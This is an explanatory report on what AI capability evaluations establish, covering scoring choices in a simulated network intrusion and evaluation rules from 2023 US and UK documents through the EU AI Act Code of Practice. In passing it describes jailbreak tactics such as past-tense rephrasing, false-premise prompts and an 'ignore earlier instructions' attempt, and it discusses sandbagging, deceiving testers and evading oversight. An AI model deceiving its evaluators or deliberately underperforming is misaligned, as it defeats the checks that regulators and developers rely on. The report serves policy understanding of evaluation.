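# What capability evaluations required by AI regulation and company commitments are meant to establish

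## What is a capability evaluation, and what kinds are there?

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show whether, or how well, an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or a practice computer network to break into, and scores the results. Researchers and companies use these tests to track progress and compare models. Since 2023, governments and the leading AI companies have also used them to find out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and to decide on what terms to release it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from 11 countries, observes that existing regulations and company commitments require risk assessment, and that major decisions about release depend on it.

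### Why developers have to test their own models

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, whereas a chess program performs only one. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Developers make them in stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights) processes a very large amount of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at a task such as predicting the next word. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, and trains it to decline certain requests. The developer then usually builds the model into a system with a chat window, content filters and web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment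 by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system.

Developers do not write a model's abilities into it. Predicting text well takes whatever skills the text reflects, whether or not developers want the model to have them, and a network that has learned to repair security flaws has learned much of what it takes to exploit them. Researchers cannot yet reliably identify these skills by inspecting the model's weights. Testing smaller models first gives only partial warning, because some capabilities appear only at larger scale. Others go unnoticed even after release. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance,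 with no change to the model itself. Developers therefore have to test a model to find out what it can do, and they may still miss something.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom, and the model refuses. The refusal is evidence of a propensity, meaning how often a model does something in ordinary use, but it is poor evidence about capability. The same model may routinely write encryption and file-search code for honest programmers, and ransomware needs little else. The refusal came from a safeguard, a measure the developer added to stop users from getting harmful output. Here the developer trained the model to refuse, but a safeguard can also be a separate filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model.

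A user who bypasses a model's safeguards can use the capability they block, and bypassing them is sometimes easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request, for example in the past tense, was enough to defeat safety training. This is why *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing a model both with and without its safeguards.

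The distinction also shows up in measurements. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and scored separately what each model knew, how well it held out against persistent attempts to extract harmful content, and how usable the content was once it gave way. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they held out. The ones that held out best did not produce less usable content when they did comply. (Jin and colleagues apply the term "dangerous capability" to all of this together, resistance included. More commonly it means only a capability that could contribute to serious harm.)

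Propensities can also affect ordinary scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured propensities such as risk aversion and found that differences in them led to predictable differences in task performance between systems of similar capability. A low score may therefore reflect caution more than lack of skill.

### The 2023 proposal for dangerous-capability evaluations

Shevlane and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, based their proposal on the same distinction. They wanted developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations to learn whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and alignment evaluations to learn whether it had the propensity to do so. They list nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion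 and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape and run copies of itself).

Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations, since they need assurance that a model will behave well across a wide range of settings. Their rule of thumb avoids that difficulty by treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. They wanted the results to inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to deploy, and how tightly to secure the model. They also called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, partly because risk depends on the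 world around the model and partly because nobody can list in advance every way it could lead to disaster.

### Four kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, often questions with known answers. Benchmarks take little labour to run because software can do the scoring, and their results can be compared across models because every model faces the same questions. Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities usually measure a proxy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that an evaluator cannot check whether an amateur with a model's help can build a bioweapon, but can check whether the model helps them pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. The US standards agency NIST recommends automated benchmarks to evaluators short of time or expertise, but acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices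 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they cannot meet every objective.

Other evaluations have the model do the work itself as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Scaffolding, the software around the model, supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from affecting anything outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses two simulated targets: a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on them. Such a test is much closer to a real attack than a quiz is, though a simulation can omit features of real systems.

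In expert red-teaming, specialists such as security professionals or biologists try to make the model fail or produce harmful output. They can follow up on a suspicious answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. The findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Much red-teaming tests the model's safeguards more than its underlying capabilities.

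An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a difficult task. Some participants attempt the task with the model's help, others with only the resources they would have anyway, such as an internet search, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. If 30% of the search group completed a laboratory procedure and 45% of the model group did, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Definitions differ on whether this counts as a capability evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes such trials as "impact evaluations", because they treat the model's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect. The Google DeepMind paper includes them. The wider definition fits regulation better, since the misuse that worries regulators usually involves a person.

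### One cyber task, from question to figure

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into seven parts: the target, the task, the evaluated subject, the system inputs, the evaluation instance, the measurement and the analysis of results. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a small company's network without human help. The target is that capability, together with the reason for testing it. Choices made in these seven parts could change the final figure.

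*The task* turns the target into something the model can attempt. Here it is a practice network with a web server open to the outside, a staff computer behind it and a file server behind that. The model succeeds if it submits a secret string of characters stored on the file server. A test of "cyber capability" could instead have been forty multiple-choice questions on network security, on which the same model might have scored 95%, or a network with alert human defenders, on which it might have scored zero. If a task is too easy, it can't distinguish between the most capable models. Two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on even the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their ability.

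An evaluation tests a particular *version of the model* under particular conditions. With *the safeguards* on, the model may refuse every time and score zero, so an evaluator interested in capability asks the developer to switch them off. *The tools* are a command line, a program that scans networks and a file for notes. Web access stays off so that the model can't look up a published solution. *The budget* is two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That may be too few. AISI found that no model finished one simulated network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

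The *prompt* is one of the system inputs. A bare instruction to find the string may not make clear what the model is allowed to do, while a page of advice may help it past the first obstacle. The evaluator tries several wordings on other practice networks and reserves this network for the final test, because tuning the prompt on the test itself can inflate the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts failing to separate tuning from testing among "the most common and consequential mistakes". It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

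Models act differently from run to run, so the evaluator also sets *the number of attempts*, here ten. In two runs, the model reaches the file server and submits the string. In five it gets only as far as the staff computer, and in three it takes over only the web server.

What counts as success belongs to the evaluation instance, and the formula that turns successes into a number is the measurement. Together they make up *the scoring rule*, and the same ten runs support very different figures:

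| Scoring rule | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average success over ten attempts | 20% |
| Partial credit for each computer reached | 63% |
| Solved at least once in ten attempts ("pass@10") | 100% |
| Solved in most attempts | 0% |

Each of these rules can be right, depending on which attacker the evaluator has in mind. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 20%, that chance is 20% for one attempt, 49% for three and 89% for ten. The ten-attempt figure fits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the one-attempt figure fits an attacker who sets off an alarm at the first failure.

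In the analysis of results, the evaluator calculates the margin of error and reads the transcripts. Two successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In the transcripts, the evaluator finds that one of the two successful runs got the string from a set-up file that should have been deleted. The last choice is *whether to count that run*, and treating it as a failure cuts the average from 20% to 10%. A reader who sees only "the model scored 10% on network intrusion" knows almost nothing about how the evaluator arrived at that number.

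### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

The one legitimate success supports a modest rule-in claim, which is a claim that a model has a capability. It shows that this model can get into this network with these tools. How much more it shows is debatable. On a philosophical account that Carro and colleagues cite, a model has a capability only if it would *reliably* succeed when it "tried", and one success in ten is hardly reliable.

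A rule-out claim, that the model lacks the capability, needs much more evidence. It has to hold for any prompts, tools and budgets an attacker might use, including ones the evaluator never thought of. If all ten runs had failed, the result would still have been consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26% per attempt, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. The model might also have deliberately underperformed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a sufficiently perceptive model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability.

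Regulators usually need the rule-out claim. Evidence that a dangerous capability exists is enough to justify demanding extra safeguards, but releasing a model without them requires confidence that the capability is absent or too weak to matter. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends treating every score as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin above it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

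## What did the US and UK governments and AI companies ask of evaluations in 2023?

Between March and November 2023, the UK and US governments issued documents that called for AI models to be tested, and leading developers agreed to some of them. The documents differ on who should run the tests, what the testers should look for and what a result would show.

### A white paper about trustworthiness

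On 29 March 2023, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a policy statement that often precedes a new law. Ministers did not intend to legislate at first. Existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. In paragraph 107, under the heading "Tools for trustworthy AI", the white paper calls for a toolbox of techniques to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Its examples are impact assessment, audit, performance testing and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Organisations would do some of this work themselves, buy the rest from specialist firms, and learn whether their technology was "aligned with relevant regulatory requirements".

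Paragraph 107 concerns trustworthiness, which is a different property from capability, although later writers have cited it as a call to measure capabilities. A model that learns to design toxins becomes more capable and, if anything, less trustworthy. An auditor could approve a company's record-keeping and bias checks without learning whether its model can design toxins.

Paragraph 86 of the white paper mentions the capabilities of foundation models, the government's term for general-purpose models. The government wrote that researchers did not agree on how such models work, what risks they pose "or even the extent of their capabilities". It proposed to monitor the risks centrally and pointed again to assurance techniques, but it did not ask anyone to test what the models could do. It thought specific regulation of large language models "premature". It also suggested tracking the computing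 power used to train a model, which is much easier to assess than data or talent, perhaps with a reporting duty for models above a certain size. The US government adopted a rule of this kind seven months later.

### The public test at DEF CON

On 4 May, the White House announced that developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would open their models to public evaluation at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas that August. "Thousands of community partners and AI experts" would explore how well the models matched two government documents: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers matters such as privacy and algorithmic discrimination, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The evaluation was meant to inform researchers and the public about the models' impacts and to let developers fix any problems the testers found.

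In the announcement, the White House also made the year's strictest statement on independence, saying that effective evaluation includes testing "independent of government or the companies that have developed them". A government institute is not an independent tester by that standard. On a White House press call the evening before, a reporter asked whether the evaluation would continue as new products came out. An official called the event "an important first step" but did not commit to any evaluation after August.

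By August Cohere and Meta had joined. The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, names eight model makers and lists SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence as the organisers. The organisers set 21 challenges, each tied to a principle in the Blueprint. In one, participants tried to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. In others they tried to make it get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range or add them as administrators of a fictional company's network. No challenge dealt specifically with weapons. The network challenge tested the model's safeguards against being talked into a mistake, not its ability to break into systems.

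Participants submitted a conversation for grading once they believed they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 participants over two and a half days, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Graders accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or 42%. (The slides print 45%, which doesn't match their own counts.) The organisers' full report followed in 2024, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates from it:

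| What participants tried to get from the chatbot | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| Invented geography | 61% |
| False statements about US law | 45% |
| Unequal treatment from overcorrecting for bias | 40% |
| A claim that some groups of people are less valuable | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

The percentages cover only attempts that participants submitted because they thought they had won, so the first row does not mean that chatbots got three in four sums wrong. About 15% of all conversations ended in an accepted submission, and in those conversations someone was trying hard to cause a failure. It is also unclear what total the percentages are based on, because 2,702 is the number of submissions according to ITPro Today but the number accepted according to the slides.

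According to the report's summary, which appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. Ordering a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 tries, according to ITPro Today, while a question with a false premise often worked. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when a participant asked about the effects of its being the world's biggest, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore. A user who sincerely held a mistaken belief could get the same kind of answer. The summary also lists role-play among the strategies that worked, but ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted familiar versions, such as a request to act as an evil twin.

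The data could not show which company's model was safest, because the organisers did not label the outputs by developer. Some developers had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. A failure might therefore reflect the model or the lack of a filter around it. The exercise was also not fully independent in the sense of the May announcement, because employees of Cohere and Google, whose models were among the eight, helped write the report. The report nevertheless described its analysis as independent.

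Alan Mislove, an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in August that the office had given technical advice on the design of the challenge. The organisers were still analysing the results, but he concluded that external red-teaming "can be an effective tool to identify novel AI risks", including bias and threats to privacy. He also hoped that the event would create a norm of continuous outside testing. Participants did find failures, but many of them, such as bad arithmetic and invented facts, were already well known. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the second edition, held in 2024, as "less flashy and more procedural".

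### What the companies promised in July and September

In July, several AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the first of them the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", so that both their own staff and outside experts would do the testing. They agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas:

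- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways in which a system could make it easier to develop or use weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting security flaws
- the effects of a system's interactions and use of tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Three of these areas (weapons, cyber-offence and self-proliferation) overlap with the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed the same year. Deception, persuasion and situational awareness are also among the nine, but the companies' commitments don't list them. Tests for bias mostly measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to produce. The companies also noted that cyber capabilities have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system", so a high score in that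 area would not necessarily count against a model.

In the same passage as the promise, the companies warned that safety and capability evaluations are "an open area of scientific inquiry, and more work remains to be done". They were committing to use a method and to help work out how to do it properly. In the fourth commitment, on rewards for outsiders who report problems, they accepted that systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming". Both statements weigh against treating an evaluation that finds no problems as proof of safety.

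The commitments also had a narrow scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. They therefore did not cover products already on the market in July 2023. The companies did not say how to measure overall power, and a model unusually capable in biology but ordinary in other areas might never have been covered.

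In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* widened the scope to any generative model more powerful than the best one its own developer had made. Under the July wording, a company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could have released several better models without testing any of them, as long as none passed the frontier. The September wording would have covered them all. But under the new text, developers had to attend to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Deciding which tests are relevant requires some knowledge of the model's capabilities, which the tests are supposed to provide.

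In both versions, the companies promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the safety evaluations the company had run, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". That last phrase is the closest the commitments come to making test results a basis for release, but the companies did not define fitness. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. This exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but it let the developer decide what the public should see. The promise did not cover models that a company used only internally.

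The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations.

### A duty to report, under Executive Order 14110

On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order directs federal agencies, but this one also applied to private companies through the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order's first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, which requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Testing would help ensure that systems worked as intended, resisted misuse and complied with federal law.

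The reporting duty covered developers of potential "dual-use foundation models". These were models that showed "high levels of performance", or could easily be modified to show them, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The legal definition treated a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards, so a model counted even if its developer had tried to stop users from reaching those capabilities.

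Nobody can tell whether a model meets a definition of this kind without testing the model first. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The amount of computation is a rough substitute for capability, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, which mattered because companies also had to report planned training runs.

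Section 4.2 required companies to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST was to write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for people outside governments
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
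- self-replication

During that interim period, a company that had not tested for one of these had nothing to report about it. Section 4.2 called for information "on an ongoing basis", set no pass mark and did not make release depend on the government's view of the results. ITPro Today described the order more strictly, as requiring companies to perform red-team tests and report the results before release.

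The order uses "performance" in two opposite senses. In its definition of a dual-use model, high performance means the model is dangerous. Section 4.2 required companies to describe "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", where better performance means the model helps attackers less. A developer could therefore report improved results after training the model to refuse more often, even though its capabilities had not changed. To interpret such a report, an official would need to know whether the safeguards were on during testing, which section 4.2 did not require companies to state.

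Two other instructions dealt with capabilities more directly. NIST had 270 days to launch an initiative on "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", with a focus on capabilities that could cause harm. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could produce outputs that represent nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The tools also had to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", which meant looking ahead to models that did not yet exist.

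The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) recorded that companies had complied with the reporting duty by notifying the Commerce Department of red-team results, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models. The duty ended when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, although a 2026 order contains some similar tasks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

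### Bletchley Park and the UK's AI Safety Institute

The UK held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies endorsed a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that developers and governments should assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment, "including by evaluating for potentially harmful capabilities".

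Developers kept the responsibility for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed in their own countries. They planned to share the results, where they safely could, with countries where the models would be deployed. Most of the companies in the session were American, so this division would have left much of the work to the United States and made other countries depend on what it chose to share. The participants said they aimed to support "public trust in AI safety". Axios noted in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* that the agreement was non-binding and that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when.

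The UK launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. (It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to a note in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.) The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives several reasons for government testing. Developers followed no common standard, and most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where governments and outsiders could not verify the results. The government also believed that only governments had the very sensitive knowledge needed for tests that bear on national security. Axios quotes Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as objecting to companies that "mark their own homework".

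The institute's early evaluations would likely cover four areas. The first was dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology and weapons acquisition. The second was societal impacts, from biased outputs to effects on democracy, which the institute might study partly after release through usage data and incident reports. The third was safeguards, which staff would attack to find their limits. The fourth was abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving overseers or replicating autonomously. This list is broader than the companies' July list and includes deception and persuasion, which the companies had left out.

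The mission of the UK's AI Safety Institute was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". It expected evaluations to lead to better-informed decisions by governments and companies, and to provide "an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". Its goal was not "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Under its definition, an evaluation "does not constitute a pass/fail test". The institute also doubted that evaluations could fully establish the limits of a model's capabilities, and it planned research on the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do.

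The UK government was less careful in its publicity. Its press release of the same day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, describes a body "tasked with testing the safety of emerging types of AI" and mentions giving the British people "peace of mind". Someone who read only the press release could reasonably have expected the institute to certify models.

Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated that it would not call any system safe. It described safety testing as "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice" and its own work as a secondary check. It also described its studies from before the summit. In one, it worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to break a cyberattack into separate tasks and compare language models with experts on each. They concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks.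 The study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not measure uplift.

In another study, the institute gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute used this rise to tell ministers to expect more capable models soon, which was reasonable, although a score of 60% is weak evidence that any of these models could help with a biological weapon.

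### What the results were for

Much of the testing in these documents was meant to find flaws. Executive Order 14110 defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and DEF CON participants spent their two and a half days red-teaming. A developer can start on a repair from the transcript of one clear failure, and at that stage it matters little how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

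Informing the public requires different evidence. A person choosing between two chatbots, or a journalist comparing two companies, needs results from the same tasks on named versions of the models. The DEF CON data did not name the model versions, and the companies' commitments did not require common tests. The UK institute also keeps its methods confidential because developers could otherwise manipulate the results. Informing the public also differs from supporting "public trust", as the Bletchley participants wanted to do, because an honest report on a dangerous model ought to lower trust in it.

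A rule-in claim is often enough to warn a government. An official who learns that a model can carry out part of a cyberattack can alert network operators without knowing the model's upper limit, and a false alarm does less harm than a missed threat. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 and the UK institute's early warning system both served this purpose. Testing early and tracking the trend across models help provide such warnings, even when each measurement is rough.

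Supporting release decisions is the most demanding use of evaluations, because someone has to decide how much capability is too much and then either support a rule-out claim or show that the safeguards are strong enough. The companies spoke of "fitness for deployment", and the Bletchley participants wanted testing before release, but none of the 2023 documents specified a test result that should stop a release. The White House wrote in its introduction to the July commitments that companies must satisfy themselves of a product's safety before they release it. However, a company could have run every test it promised, found a serious dangerous capability, reported it to the Commerce Department and released the model anyway, without breaching any of the eight commitments or section 4.2 of the order.

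## What do laws, government programmes and pledges require now?

As of December 2026, the European Union requires developers to evaluate their most advanced AI models, while California requires large developers to publish an account of how they evaluate theirs. A developer can meet California's requirement by accurately describing very little testing, so the two laws may produce very different evidence. The US federal government requires neither, but it has designed a voluntary test of cyber capabilities.

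### The pledge in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went beyond the 2023 pledges and accepted that a model could turn out to be too dangerous to deploy. The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training
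- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all
- publish a safety framework on these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025

Capability evaluations are one source of evidence for these assessments. The companies agreed to consider a model's capabilities and, "as appropriate", the results of internal and external evaluations. They did not agree on which capabilities to test, how to test them or how thoroughly. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so two companies could get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions without either breaking the commitments. The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them.

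The pledges have mainly influenced the form of later rules. The EU's code of practice and California's law both rely on the same kind of document, in which a company sets out its own thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one.

### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It places extra duties on companies that put models "with systemic risk" on the market. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

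Under Article 55 of the Act, these providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). The testing must help identify and reduce systemic risks, so publishing a model's scores in school mathematics would not be enough. It is hard to use methods that are both standardised and state of the art, because the best ones are often too new to have been standardised.

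Article 55 leaves the details to a code of practice, which providers may use to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), experts who chaired the drafting, produced the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most relevant providers have signed, although Meta declined in July 2025. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

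### What the Code requires of a test

Signatories must assess every model with systemic risk for four specified risks, and for any others they identify:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

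The Code's descriptions of weapons and cyberattack risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This concerns uplift, which a quiz score alone cannot establish. The Code accordingly lists human uplift studies among its example methods, along with question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. Signatories may choose their methods, provided these suit the model and the risk, but they must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

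An appendix lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk. They include long-horizon planning, automating AI research, evading human oversight, recognising an evaluation, deception and persuasion. Signatories use the list to look for risks, but they don't have to run a separate test for each entry.

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the chance that it deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They must put in at least as much skill as the attackers in their own risk scenarios, and give the model tools like those it will have in ordinary use. In a test like the network intrusion described earlier, an evaluator who stops at two million tokens has not met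 the standard if a plausible attacker could pay for thirty million. But signatories write the scenarios themselves, so one that considers only lone amateurs needs to match only what amateurs can do.

*Rigour* means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the same network test, a leftover set-up file containing the secret string weakens internal validity, because a success may not reflect skill at intrusion. A network without human defenders weakens external validity, because the result may not carry over to real companies. Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the test and get a similar result. The Code sets no numerical minimum for any of these standards, such as a number of attempts or a margin of error.

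The Code is more specific about *time and resources*. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, including designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. Because this is an example, a signatory could defend a shorter period. Evaluators should also have, as appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

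A signatory must have *outside evaluators* test the model in addition to doing its own tests, with two exceptions. The first applies when the signatory has searched early and found no one qualified. It may then proceed without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. To qualify, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no differences that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.

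The "similarly safe or safer" exception relies heavily on cheap benchmarks. A low score helps exempt the model from more thorough tests that might have shown the score was misleading. The reference model may not have been assessed under the Code either, because a signatory can use a model that was already on the market when the Code was published, provided it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception probably helps smaller and cheaper models most, since a new frontier model usually outscores its predecessors.

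### From a result to a decision

Signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, they must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. When they compare a model with these tiers, they add a safety margin, partly in case evaluations underestimated the model. If the risk is unacceptable, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

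The Code therefore requires a rule-out claim, in which the signatory explains in writing why either the model lacks a dangerous level of capability or its safeguards are good enough. But the signatory itself defines the tiers and decides whether the claim holds.

Before release, the signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must give the evaluation results, explain how testers elicited the model's capabilities and scored the results, and compare the model's risks when its safeguards are in place to its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. An official should therefore be able to tell whether a model is less capable or just more likely to refuse, which the 2023 US order did not ensure.

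It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Even five transcripts could show that a model was refusing the task or that a tool had stopped working, but they are weak evidence of how often either happened. Signatories must set out the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. The public sees at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

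### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that blocking an evaluation is punishable even if the model turns out to be harmless.

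Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It does not routinely test new models. A provider that has done its own assessment and sent its report does not have to wait for approval, so The Next Web overstated the European rule when it described American developers as facing demands for "pre-release review" from two governments.

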